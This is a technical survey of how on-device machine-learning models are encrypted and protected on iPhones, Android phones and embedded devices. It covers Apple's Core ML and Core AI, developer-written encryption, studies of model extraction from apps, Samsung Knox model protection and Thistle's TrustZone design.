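The missing documentation is fairly strong evidence that Core AI has no model encryption, because Apple presented Core ML's encryption in a talk and still documents the `--encrypt` setting. It doesn't rule out an option in the compiler or the specialization settings, or one that Apple adds later. A developer who needs encryption should check both places before moving a model to Core AI, and should assume that an .aimodel in an app is readable unless Apple documents otherwise for the current version.

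Core ML's encryption doesn't carry over to Core AI automatically. The two frameworks use different formats, so a developer has to convert the original network again to get an .aimodel file, and the Core ML key has no documented use with that file.

Custom encryption is also awkward, because the loading methods in Apple's *AIModel* start from a file or a saved reference to the cache. An app that downloads an encrypted .aimodel would apparently have to write a decrypted copy to the phone's storage first, and Core AI would then add its specialized copy. Core ML can load a model from memory, but the developer post *MLModelAsset(specification:blobMapping:) with mlprogram model* reports drastically slower predictions when it does.

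For now, a company that depends on Apple's encryption has good reason to keep its model in Core ML. The effect on speed varies by model. The image generator ran 1.4 to 1.6 times faster in Core AI than in Core ML, but in one comparison on an iPhone 17 Pro, Ultralytics' small model took 3.06 milliseconds in Core AI and 1.53 in Core ML.

A company could also divide its model, keeping the valuable part encrypted in Core ML and running the rest in Core AI. A developer on Apple's forum has built an app that can run the two halves of a model in different frameworks, though for reasons unrelated to encryption. The app has to convert the data passed between the frameworks, and the developer asked Apple how long the conversion takes.

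## Encryption written by app developers on Android and iOS

Developers who can't or don't want to use a platform's encryption can write their own. They choose the cipher, deliver the key and decrypt the model in the app's code. This lets them decide who gets the key, but it puts the key and the whole plaintext model in the app's process memory. On an iPhone, it can also force them to choose between writing plaintext files to storage and running the model slowly.

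### How an app decrypts its own model

Fritz AI's tutorial, written before Apple offered model encryption, gives an example for iPhone apps. A small program on the developer's computer encrypts the model with a passphrase, and the developer adds the encrypted file to the app. When the app needs the model, it decrypts the file with the same passphrase, saves the decrypted model and loads it through Core ML. On iOS 13 and later, the example uses AES-GCM, a form of AES that also detects changes to the encrypted file.

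The tutorial doesn't explain how the app should get the passphrase. Developers who write it into the app's code can make it harder to find by scattering it in pieces or calculating it when the app runs. Downloading it from the company's server keeps it out of the app file. Either way, with an ordinary cipher, the complete key must be in the app's memory during decryption.

The example also uses the first 32 bytes of the passphrase directly as the AES key. That is safe if the passphrase is random, but a developer who picks a memorable English sentence gets a key that is much easier to guess than a random 256-bit key.

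The key and the model are exposed at these points:

1. The developer's computer has both the key and the plaintext model.
2. The app file contains the encrypted model, and also the key if the developer wrote it into the code.
3. If the key comes from a server, the owner of a rooted or jailbroken phone can watch the app receive it.
4. During decryption, the key and the plaintext are in the app's process memory.
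5. The app gives the plaintext to an inference library, the software that runs the model, either as a block of memory or as a file in the phone's storage.
6. The library keeps the weights in memory while the model is loaded. The app's own decrypted copy may stay there too.

Apple's kernel decrypts a model one page at a time, but an app usually decrypts the whole file at once. *Mind Your Weight(s)*, by Sun and colleagues, found that programmers nearly always set aside a block of memory the same size as the encrypted file. An attacker who knows the file's size can therefore recognise the decrypted model even if its format is unfamiliar.

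Some developers disguise the model instead of encrypting it, or do both. *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes one tool that turns a model into C++ code and another that strips all readable text from the file. A third, MMGuard, adds an extra input to the network so that the model gives wrong answers unless the app supplies a secret token. These methods make a stolen file harder to understand or use, but an attacker can watch for MMGuard's token as they would for a key, because the app has to supply it.

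### How many Android apps encrypted their models

Sun and colleagues carried out the most detailed study of developer-written encryption in real apps. They collected 46,753 Android apps, 12,711 from Google Play and the rest from two Chinese stores, Tencent My App and 360 Mobile Assistant. Their program unpacked each app and searched its code libraries for words that indicate machine learning, such as "tensorflow". It then looked for model files by name, folder and size.

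To identify encrypted models, the program measured each file's entropy, or how unpredictable its bytes are. The scale runs from 0, when every byte is the same, to 8, when the bytes look completely random. Encrypted data looks random, while the weights and layer names in a readable model form patterns. Unencrypted models typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5. The researchers set the threshold for encryption at 7.99 and excluded compressed files, which can also look random.

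An encrypted file smaller than about 18 KB would usually fall below the threshold and count as unprotected, because even random data scores below 8 when there is little of it. The program also missed 30 of 219 apps known to contain machine learning. The study counted only encryption as protection, so a disguised model counted as unprotected.

The program found 1,468 apps with on-device models, and 602 of them (41 percent) didn't encrypt any of their models. Many other apps encrypted only some of theirs, so the unprotected share of individual models was higher, at 65 percent (4,254 of 6,522).

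On Google Play, 26 percent of the apps with models protected them, compared with 59 percent on Tencent My App and 66 percent on 360 Mobile Assistant. One likely reason is that many Chinese apps used models bought from specialist companies. More than 79 percent of the apps that used the framework of SenseTime, a Chinese company that sells face-recognition software, had encrypted models, compared with around 20 percent for TensorFlow and NCNN, which are free to use. Companies that sell models depend on keeping them secret, so they, rather than the app developers, probably did much of the encryption found in the survey.

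### Recovering the encrypted models

The researchers then tried to recover encrypted models from 82 apps, allowing about two hours for each. They ran the apps on phones they controlled and used an ordinary instrumentation tool to search the apps' memory for decrypted models. They kept the method simple to find out what a competent but not exceptional attacker could do.

Getting an app to load its model was often the hardest part. Many of the Chinese apps offered loans or banking and required a local phone number or bank account. The researchers got 29 apps to load their models and recovered plaintext from 18, or 62 percent, although the paper reports 66 percent.

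That percentage doesn't apply to all 866 apps with encrypted models. The researchers chose the Chinese apps partly for the popularity of their models, and they recovered models from only 22 percent of the 82 apps they started with. Most of the other 64 apps never loaded a model during the test, so their encryption wasn't tested. When an app did load its model, a simple tool usually recovered it, and the researchers attributed the 11 failures to the tool's limits.

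The paper lists 15 of the recovered models, and 12 of them were still intact in memory when the app was about to release it, because the app had not overwritten the plaintext after use. Overwriting it would have given attackers less time, but it wouldn't have removed any copy of the weights that the inference library was still using.

Extra encryption did not help either. One loan app encrypted each of its models, packed them into an archive and encrypted the archive too. The app had to decrypt both layers before it could use the models, and the researchers found the decrypted models in its memory. A malware detector left its model readable but encrypted the list of more than a thousand app features that the model expected as input. The researchers recovered the list when the app decrypted it.

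### One model in 81 apps

The 18 successful extractions affected 347 apps, about 40 percent of those with encrypted models, because many apps contained identical encrypted files. Companies such as SenseTime sell the same model to many customers. Only 22 percent of the encrypted models in the survey appeared in a single app, and the most common one, which checks whether a camera is pointed at a live person, was in 81 apps.

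An attacker can therefore choose the easiest app to attack. A bank may require an account before its app loads the model, but this doesn't protect the model if a photo app loads the same one as soon as the user opens the camera.

Model theft can weaken security as well as reduce sales. Someone with a private copy of a liveness check can look for a photo or video that fools it, then try it on every app that uses the same check. In the survey, 872 apps, or 59 percent of those with on-device models, used some kind of liveness detection. More than 100 apps used models for banking and loans, and some of these compared a short video of the applicant with the photo on an identity card.

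Some sellers' software checks the app developer's licence before it decrypts a model. Developers usually shipped the licence unprotected in the app, so another company could copy it and use the seller's own software to decrypt the model. The researchers found 60 cases in which different companies used the same licence, including one licence shared by 12 companies. Some of the sharing may have been legitimate. At the time, Face++, another seller of face-recognition models, charged between $50,000 and $200,000 a year for a licence that worked offline.

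The researchers contacted 12 large companies whose models had leaked, and five replied. One company that hadn't encrypted its models was waiting for hardware that could protect them, and another assumed that determined users might eventually get some of the model data but couldn't use it in practice. A company whose encrypted models had leaked started working on stronger protection.

Apple's encryption would not solve the problem of shared models. Each customer's development team would have its own key, so the encrypted files would differ, but they would contain the same weights. An attacker who recovered the weights from one customer's app would have the model used in all the others.

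### Studies since 2020

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the full survey. In the closest follow-up, Nayan and colleagues ran the same detection program on about 210,000 Android apps dating from 2020 onwards. They found 16,500 models, or about 3,000 after removing duplicates. They could extract 49 percent of all the models in plaintext, and 34 percent of the distinct ones. The share they could extract rose over the four years they studied.

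These percentages are lower than the 65 percent in the earlier survey, but that doesn't mean more developers now encrypt their models. The apps came from a different collection, and a model that the program couldn't extract as plaintext may have been in an unfamiliar format, not encrypted. Nayan and colleagues found only 27 distinct encrypted models in the two formats that the earlier extraction tool was built for.

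They tried that tool on 10 of the 27 apps and did not recover a single complete model. Some apps blocked the instrumentation tool or never loaded their model, and others required a foreign phone number or a bank account. The tool also could not reliably find where a model began and ended in memory. These obstacles don't come from the encryption itself, but they protect models from an attacker who wants thousands of them with little effort. They are much less effective against a competitor who wants one particular model and is willing to work around them.

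Newer tools automate more of the work. Huang and colleagues describe DeMistify, which analyses an app's code, monitors the app as it runs and reuses its model. According to Tsiatsikas and colleagues, it worked on 1,250 of 1,511 apps, even though some developers had used encryption or obfuscation. Many of these apps probably had unprotected models, so the result isn't a success rate against encryption. Huang and colleagues still consider model theft "far from trivial" when developers use their own encryption and inference software.

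*THEMIS* (2025) provides indirect evidence about more recent apps. It presents a tool that adds a watermark, a hidden mark of ownership, to models in finished apps so that an owner can later identify a stolen copy. To add the watermark, the tool has to read the model and rebuild it in an editable form. It succeeded in 81 percent of 403 Google Play apps, which suggests that outsiders could still read the models in most of them. The paper also reports that few mobile apps use secure hardware to protect their models, partly because supporting other companies' models is complicated.

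### The missing count for iPhone apps

Nobody appears to have published a count of iPhone apps that use Apple's model encryption. The 2022 survey by Hu and colleagues couldn't have produced one because, to exclude false matches, it kept only models that loaded and made a prediction on random data. An encrypted Core ML model would normally fail this test, since it needs a key from Apple. The 638 Core ML models in the results were therefore almost certainly all unencrypted, and the number of encrypted models the test removed is unknown.

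Some companies protected their Android apps more carefully than their iPhone apps. Hu and colleagues chose 226 models from iPhone apps and looked for their counterparts in the Android versions. In 24 cases, the Android developer had added protection such as disguising or compressing the model. The photo app EnhanceFox disguised its models on Android, but its iPhone version contained compiled Core ML models that the researchers could load. They attribute the difference to Android's reputation as the less secure system.

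iPhone apps are hard to study because FairPlay encrypts their program code. Researchers need a jailbroken Apple device to get past this encryption, as Magin, Scherf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring While Playing Fair*. Counting encrypted models should be easier, because their "encryptioninfo" folder is visible without decrypting anything. But a count based on app files would miss models that apps download after installation.

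### What Google offers for custom models

Google delivers developers' models but doesn't appear to encrypt them. In October 2024, the Android Developers Blog (2024) announced Play for On-device AI, a service for distributing custom models through the Google Play store. Developers put their models in "AI packs" of up to 1.5 GB each, according to Google's documentation, *Play for On-device AI (beta)*. Google Play can deliver a pack with the app, in the background just after installation, or when the app asks for it. Developers can also send different models to different phones, for example based on how much memory they have.

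Models that Google Play delivers after installation go into the app's internal storage, where the app opens them like any other file. The documentation doesn't mention encrypting the models or delivering keys. It tells developers that only their own apps should use the models, but this rule doesn't stop the owner of a rooted phone from copying the files.

Developers can encrypt a model themselves before putting it in an AI pack, but they then have to deliver the key and write the decryption code. Encryption may also make updates larger. When a model changes slightly, Google Play sends only the differences between the old and new files. If the developer encrypts the new version with a new key or starting value, nearly every byte changes, and the phone has to download almost the whole file again.

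AICore, an Android system service, runs Gemini Nano, Google's own language model, for apps that need to summarise or rewrite text. Google lists its Recorder and Gboard apps among the users. An app that relies on Gemini Nano has no model of its own to protect. According to a summary of a 2026 conference talk by AI Engineer (2026), AICore handles making the model run efficiently on each phone, while developers who choose a custom model have to do this themselves. As far as these documents show, they also have to protect that model themselves. Samsung offers more protection on its own Android devices through Knox.

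### The iPhone model that ran slowly from memory

The forum post *MLModelAsset(specification:blobMapping:) with mlprogram model* describes a developer's attempt in June 2026 to prevent model theft on iPhones and Macs by keeping the plaintext model out of storage. The app downloaded a model package encrypted with AES-GCM, got the key from the company's server, and stored the key in the keychain, Apple's protected storage for passwords and keys.

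The app decrypted the package in memory and separated the description of the network from the weights. It then passed both to Core ML through an interface that accepts data from memory instead of a file. The model loaded and predicted correctly, but every prediction was "drastically slower" than with the compiled version of the same model on the same device. The developer gave no times. In both cases, the settings allowed Core ML to use all the device's processors.

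The model may have run slowly because Core ML skipped the compilation step that prepares a model for the GPU and Neural Engine, and ran it in a more general way instead. When the developer labelled the weights exactly as the network's description did, Core ML tried to compile the model and failed with an error that a model in memory "must not have a blob file reference", meaning a reference to a separate weights file. With a different label, the error disappeared and the model ran slowly. The developer asked Apple whether the difference in speed was unavoidable.

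The app also had to keep the decrypted data in memory for as long as it used the model. When it released the data early, the model produced invalid numbers or the app crashed, evidently because Core ML was still reading the weights from the app's own copy. The app therefore could not overwrite the plaintext after loading, a precaution that would have been sensible in the Android apps. Someone who could read the app's memory would have found the complete weights there whenever the model was loaded.

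The developer knew of a faster method, which was to decrypt the model into a temporary folder, have Core ML compile and load it from there, and then delete the files. Predictions were fast, but the plaintext files were briefly in storage and could stay there if the app crashed before deleting them. Core ML also cannot detect that such a model is secret, so any prepared version it stores for later loads might contain readable weights.

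Keeping the decrypted model out of temporary files is more useful on a Mac than on an iPhone. On an unmodified iPhone, other apps can't read the temporary folder. The owner of a jailbroken iPhone can read the weights from memory anyway, so avoiding temporary files only makes the weights less convenient to copy, and it slows predictions for every customer. On a Mac, the owner and other software can often read files much more easily than another app's memory.

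Developers don't have to make this choice with Apple's encryption, because Core ML reads the compiled model through the kernel's decrypted mapping. An app can't copy this design, since only Apple can install a decrypter in the kernel. The developer's post doesn't explain why the company didn't use Apple's encryption. Perhaps the company also wanted to support Intel Macs, where Apple's encryption apparently doesn't work.

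### Compared with Core ML encryption

| | Own encryption, key in the app | Own encryption, key from a server | Core ML encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the key | The developer and anyone who finds it in the app file | The developer and customers' phones | Apple, the developer and customers' phones |
| Where decryption happens | In the app | In the app | In the kernel, through FairPlay |
| Key in the app's memory | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
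| Plaintext in storage | If the app writes temporary files | If the app writes temporary files | Not in the compiled model |
| Plaintext in the app's memory | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly |

Encryption written by app developers differs from Apple's FairPlay mainly in how it handles the key. If an attacker captures a developer's key from an app's memory, they can decrypt the model on any computer, along with later versions if the developer doesn't change the key. FairPlay makes the key much harder to get, so an attacker usually has to recover the decrypted model from a running app and repeat the work for each new version.

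A company with its own server has more control over who receives a key. It can require a login or payment first, stop giving keys to a customer who breaks the rules, and encrypt each customer's download with a different key. A stolen key then decrypts only one customer's copy, although the weights are the same in every copy.

Self-written encryption also has the advantage of differing between apps. Because Apple decrypts every Core ML model the same way, a tool like lifr0m's could in principle work on many apps. An attacker may have to study a developer's own method from scratch, which can deter someone who isn't after that particular model. This advantage disappears when a company sells the same encrypted model and decryption software to dozens of app developers, as SenseTime did.

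For most iPhone apps, Apple's encryption is the better choice, because it keeps the key out of the app and keeps the compiled model encrypted in storage without slowing down predictions. It makes more sense for developers to write their own encryption if they need to support Android or Intel Macs, or can't accept depending on Apple's key server. They should deliver the key separately from the app and, where the inference library allows it, overwrite the decrypted copy as soon as the model has loaded.

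## Samsung Knox model protection and Thistle's TrustZone decryption

Samsung and Thistle, a company that makes security and update software for embedded devices, have both designed model protection that uses the isolated area Arm's TrustZone creates. Samsung's design keeps keys there, and Thistle's both keeps keys and decrypts the model there. Neither runs the model there, so the plaintext weights end up in ordinary memory. Samsung discontinued its feature with Android 15, so developers can't use it on current phones.

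### Wrapping a model for Samsung phones

Samsung introduced Knox ML Model Protection in 2021. Developers encrypted their models on a Windows or Linux computer with a Samsung tool. According to Samsung Knox's *Knox ML Encryption Tool*, they had to supply the model, a version number for the package, and a list of apps that could use it. The last version of the tool accepted seven formats, including Core ML's .mlmodel, which it converted to the open ONNX format.

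The list contained each app's package name, which is Android's identifier for the app, and a hash of the developer's signing certificate. Anyone can reuse a package name, but only the real developer can sign the app with the right key. The first version of the tool apparently relied on the name alone, since Samsung Knox's *Knox ML Encryption Tool Revision* lists the hash as a requirement from version 1.1 onwards.

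The list was part of a policy file. According to the Samsung Knox white paper, the policy also set a minimum version for each app, so a developer could stop an old version with a security flaw from opening newly encrypted models.

The tool combined the encrypted model and the policy into one package. Samsung Knox's *Encrypt and execute model* told developers that they could publish this package openly, inside the app or on a public server, without exposing the model.

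### Samsung's keys

The white paper describes a chain of keys that starts with the Model Origin Key, a public-private key pair. Samsung included the public key, which can only encrypt, in the encryption tool. Samsung kept the private key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for storing keys, and sent it to customers' phones.

For each package, the tool generated a random Model Root Key and encrypted it with the public half of the Model Origin Key. It then used HMAC-SHA256, a function that mixes a key with other data, to calculate two more keys:

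- Model Decryption Key = HMAC-SHA256(Model Root Key, salt, constant A)
- Model Validation Key = HMAC-SHA256(Model Root Key, salt, constant B)

The salt is a random value the tool chose for each package, and the constants are fixed text. Because the constants differ, someone who learns one of the two keys can't work out the other.

The tool encrypted the model using AES-GCM with a 256-bit Model Decryption Key. It split large models into blocks so that the phone could decrypt several at once. GCM's integrity check also covered each block's position, so an attacker couldn't rearrange the blocks unnoticed.

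The tool used the Model Validation Key to calculate an authentication code for the policy and the package's other descriptive data. If an attacker added their own app to the list, the code no longer matched and the phone refused to decrypt the model.

Samsung's server sent a phone the private half of the Model Origin Key only once, when the phone first set up the feature. The phone had to pass Knox Attestation, Samsung's check on its integrity, to receive the key. The key went to an applet, a small program in TrustZone, which could use it only if the phone was running trusted firmware.

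Apple generates separate keys for developers' models, but Samsung gave the same public key to everyone who downloaded a given version of its tool. Many developers' models must therefore have depended on the same private key, and every phone that used the feature had a copy of it. Anyone who extracted that key from TrustZone on one phone could have decrypted all those developers' packages.

The shared key also had advantages. A phone that already had the key could open new models without contacting Samsung, so a server outage after an app update would have affected few existing users. Samsung also doesn't describe any key file that developers had to keep safe, like the one developers must protect when they use Apple's encryption.

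### Where the phone decrypted the model

The Knox ML Service, a system service outside TrustZone, did most of the work. Samsung describes the process roughly as follows:

1. The app opens a session with the Knox ML Service and gives it the encrypted package.
2. The service compares the app's name, signing key and version with the policy.
3. The service requests the model's key from the applet in TrustZone.
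4. The applet checks the authentication code, calculates the Model Decryption Key and returns it to the service.
5. The service decrypts the model and passes it to the processor that will run it.
6. The app sends inputs to the service and gets predictions back.

The Model Origin Key stays in TrustZone, but the key that decrypts the model leaves TrustZone in the fourth step. The service then holds the plaintext model in memory that it shares with other parts of the system.

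The calls in Samsung Knox's *Knox SDK for Model Protection deployment* let an app open a model, send it data and collect the results, but none of them returns the decrypted model. This protects the model better than Core ML, which almost certainly leaves the plaintext in the app's own memory. An attacker who attached an instrumentation tool to an app using the Knox SDK would find inputs and predictions, but not the model.

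An attacker who controlled the kernel could have read the service's memory instead, and Samsung describes no protection against this. The firmware check blocks one common way of getting that control, installing modified firmware. But an attacker who exploits a flaw in the running kernel doesn't have to change the firmware, so the phone would probably still pass the check.

When the app ended its session, the service cleared the model from its memory and signalled the other system services to do the same. Samsung warns that model data could remain in graphics memory for some time afterwards. Oygenblik and colleagues rebuilt complete models from copies of PC memory, including graphics memory, so an attacker who also had a description of the network might be able to use the remaining data.

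### Whitebox and blackbox attacks

Samsung distinguishes between whitebox attacks, in which the attacker can read the model, and blackbox attacks, in which the attacker can only send it inputs and see the outputs. Samsung Knox's *Review of ML attacks* explains how much this matters for three common aims:

| Aim | Whitebox attacker | Blackbox attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the model | Copies the structure and weights directly | Collects the model's answers and trains a substitute on them |
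| Find inputs that fool it | Works from the model itself | Needs thousands of attempts |
| Learn about the training data | Reconstructs data from the weights | Reconstructs data from the outputs |

A blackbox attacker can often copy a model with much less data than the original developer needed. The copy also helps with the second aim, because the attacker can test altered inputs on it first.

Samsung considers even the proven defences against whitebox attacks "at best, questionable". This gives developers a strong reason to keep the weights secret rather than try to train a model that is safe to expose.

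Samsung promised that the encrypted package alone would not expose the model to either kind of attack. For a model running on a phone, it promised protection against whitebox attacks "from all third party apps", which doesn't cover attacks by an owner who controls the kernel.

The policy guarded against blackbox attacks by keeping apps not on the developer's list from querying the model, but Samsung acknowledged that an app on the list could still attack it. In Samsung's terms, Pastuszak's experiment on an iPhone was a blackbox attack from inside the permitted app.

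A patient attacker doesn't need to tamper with the app. A photo-labeling app, for example, will label any photos its user chooses. At two seconds per photo, labeling 5,000 photos takes less than three hours.

Developers can slow blackbox attacks by hiding confidence scores from users, for example by displaying "cat" instead of "cat, 83 percent". Samsung notes that these attacks become more efficient when the attacker can see the scores. But the Knox service returned the model's raw output to the app, so an attacker who could read the app's memory would have seen the scores anyway.

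### The end of Samsung's feature

Samsung Knox announced in a developer notice that model protection would end with Android 15 and Knox 3.11. Samsung withdrew the encryption tool, removed the API from Android 15 and ended support. Samsung Knox's *Knox SDK 3.11 release notes* (2025) date that version to February 2025. There is no sign that Samsung has restored the feature in later versions, such as the one described in Samsung Knox's *Knox SDK 3.14 release notes* (2026).

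Samsung's notice gives no reason, but in the same release Samsung limited full access to Knox's programming interfaces to apps that manage company phones or work profiles. Model protection was useful to ordinary app developers too, so it may no longer have fitted Samsung's plans.

Some of Samsung's web pages still present the feature as available. Samsung Knox's overview *Machine Learning and Neural Model encryption* and its *Knox SDK frequently asked questions* don't mention that the feature has ended, and the *Package Index* still lists its programming interface. A developer who finds these pages first could plan an app around a feature that new phones don't have.

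Samsung first supported the XCover Pro, a rugged phone for workplaces, and soon added a few other rugged phones and tablets. It later added the Galaxy S10, S20 and S21 series and several Note and folding models. Samsung's list of supported devices includes no later phones.

Phones with Android 14 or older may still be able to run protected models. But a phone that has never used the feature needs the Model Origin Key from Samsung's server, and Samsung hasn't said whether that server is still running.

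The feature also worked only on Samsung phones, so a developer who wanted to reach all Android users needed another way to protect the model on other phones. Nobody appears to have published an independent test of Samsung's protection, so the only evidence for how well it worked is Samsung's own description.

### Thistle's ordinary encryption and its TrustZone design

Thistle's customers make edge devices, small computers that process data where they collect it, for example in a camera or a factory machine. In its standard product, Thistle encrypts each model file before delivery, and the device stores the file encrypted. When an application needs the model, Thistle's software decrypts it and saves the result as an ordinary file.

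Thistle's *Securing AI Model Deployment on Grinn Genio 700 SOM* recommends this procedure for that computer board, after a signature check to detect tampering. The instructions end with the application loading the decrypted file and don't include a step to delete it. Until someone deletes the file, an attacker with administrator rights can copy the model without searching the device's memory.

Thistle can also protect the model's key with a master key stored in a separate security chip, Infineon's OPTIGA Trust M, according to Microwaves & RF's *Security Software Platform Protects Embedded Computing Products*. This helps if someone steals a device and takes it apart, but a working device still has to decrypt the model.

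Thistle's *Linux Memory Protection* presents a way to protect the decrypted model too. A loader program passes the encrypted file to a small application in TrustZone. This application runs on OP-TEE, an open-source operating system for secure hardware, and decrypts the model with AES-256. It then writes the plaintext to a buffer in the main kernel's memory.

A kernel module, an add-on that runs as part of the kernel, controls access to the buffer. When a program tries to open the buffer, the module checks the program's signature and lets only approved programs through. An approved program can read the model like an ordinary file but can't change it.

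The model's key stays in OP-TEE's secure storage. OP-TEE's *Secure storage* explains that OP-TEE encrypts this storage with keys derived from a secret number unique to the device. An attacker therefore can't get the key by copying the stored files to another device.

The loader never has access to the plaintext, but the program that runs the model does. The module maps the buffer into that program's memory, much as Apple's kernel does with decrypted Core ML pages. Thistle's design therefore relies on other protections to keep attackers out of the process memory that holds the weights.

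Thistle uses AES in counter mode, which hides data but doesn't detect changes to it. If an attacker flips one bit of the encrypted file, the same bit flips in the decrypted weights. Samsung's GCM mode would detect this change. Thistle's separate signature check could also detect it, but Thistle doesn't mention using that check in this design.

### What an attacker with kernel access could read

Thistle warns that a privileged attacker "can bypass the signature gate entirely" unless the manufacturer secures the rest of the system. It requires five protections, each of which blocks a different way to bypass the check.

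The first is the strictest form of kernel lockdown, a Linux feature that restricts what administrators can do to the kernel. Linux Magazine's *Securing the Linux kernel with lockdown mode* explains that this setting stops even an administrator from reading the system's memory. But according to the Linux manual page *kernel_lockdown(7)*, administrators can still load driver modules. Modules have the same access to memory as the kernel, so Thistle also requires the kernel to reject modules without a valid signature.

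Thistle's third requirement is that the device block debugging tools from attaching to running programs, because an attacker could otherwise read the weights through the approved program. The fourth is secure boot, which stops an attacker from booting a modified kernel that skips the check. The last is a Linux feature that verifies system files as the device reads them, so that nobody can tamper with the files the approved program depends on.

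These protections are meant to keep an administrator from taking over the kernel. If an attacker gets control of it anyway, for example through a programming error, the signature check no longer protects the model. The attacker can read the whole model from the buffer, as well as the inputs, the predictions and any converted copies of the model in the approved program's memory.

The key should still be out of reach in TrustZone, but the attacker may not need it, because a compromised kernel can probably send other encrypted models to the TrustZone application and collect the decrypted results. Thistle doesn't describe how the application checks who is making a request.

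The protection from the signature check also depends on which programs the manufacturer signs, because a signature identifies a program but doesn't guarantee that it keeps the weights secret. If the manufacturer signs a general-purpose program that can run scripts, anyone who can give it a script may be able to copy the model.

Thistle's approach suits manufacturers that control the whole device. They choose the kernel and its settings, and they may never give the customer administrator rights. App developers can't impose these conditions on other companies' phones.

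It is unclear whether anyone uses the design yet. Thistle labels its programming example "hypothetical" and provides no speed measurements or list of supported devices for the feature. There also appears to be no independent test.

### Protected keys, protected decryption and protected inference

Secure hardware can hold a key, decrypt the model, or run it, and a product that does one doesn't necessarily do the others.

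| Design | Key held in secure hardware | Decryption in secure hardware | Inference in secure hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thistle with a security chip | Master key only | Apparently not | No |
| Samsung Knox | Master key only | No | No |
| Thistle's TrustZone design | Yes | Yes | No |

Keeping a key in secure hardware protects a model when the device is off or when someone copies its storage. But if only the master key stays in that hardware, the model's own key still enters ordinary memory whenever the device decrypts the model.

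Decrypting the model in secure hardware avoids this, but the benefit is limited because an attacker who can read the model's key from memory can usually read the decrypted model there too. It mainly makes a stolen model harder to share. A Samsung model key was only 32 bytes long, so someone who obtained one could have posted it online for anyone with the public package to use. Without the key, an attacker has to share the whole model.

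To hide the weights from someone who controls the kernel, the device must also run the model in isolation. In a paper on confidential inference, Anthropic describes hardware environments that have debugging features turned off and memory the kernel can't read. Neither Samsung nor Thistle describes running developers' models in such an environment.

Memory is one obstacle to running models inside TrustZone. Manufacturers keep TrustZone small to reduce what attackers can exploit, and often give it only tens of megabytes and no access to the graphics processor. Large models don't fit, and smaller ones may run slowly. Designers can choose to isolate only the most sensitive layers, but that leaves the other weights readable.

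Isolated inference also depends on the security of the isolated software, and researchers have found serious flaws in TrustZone systems. Even without such flaws, blackbox attacks remain possible because the app has to receive predictions.
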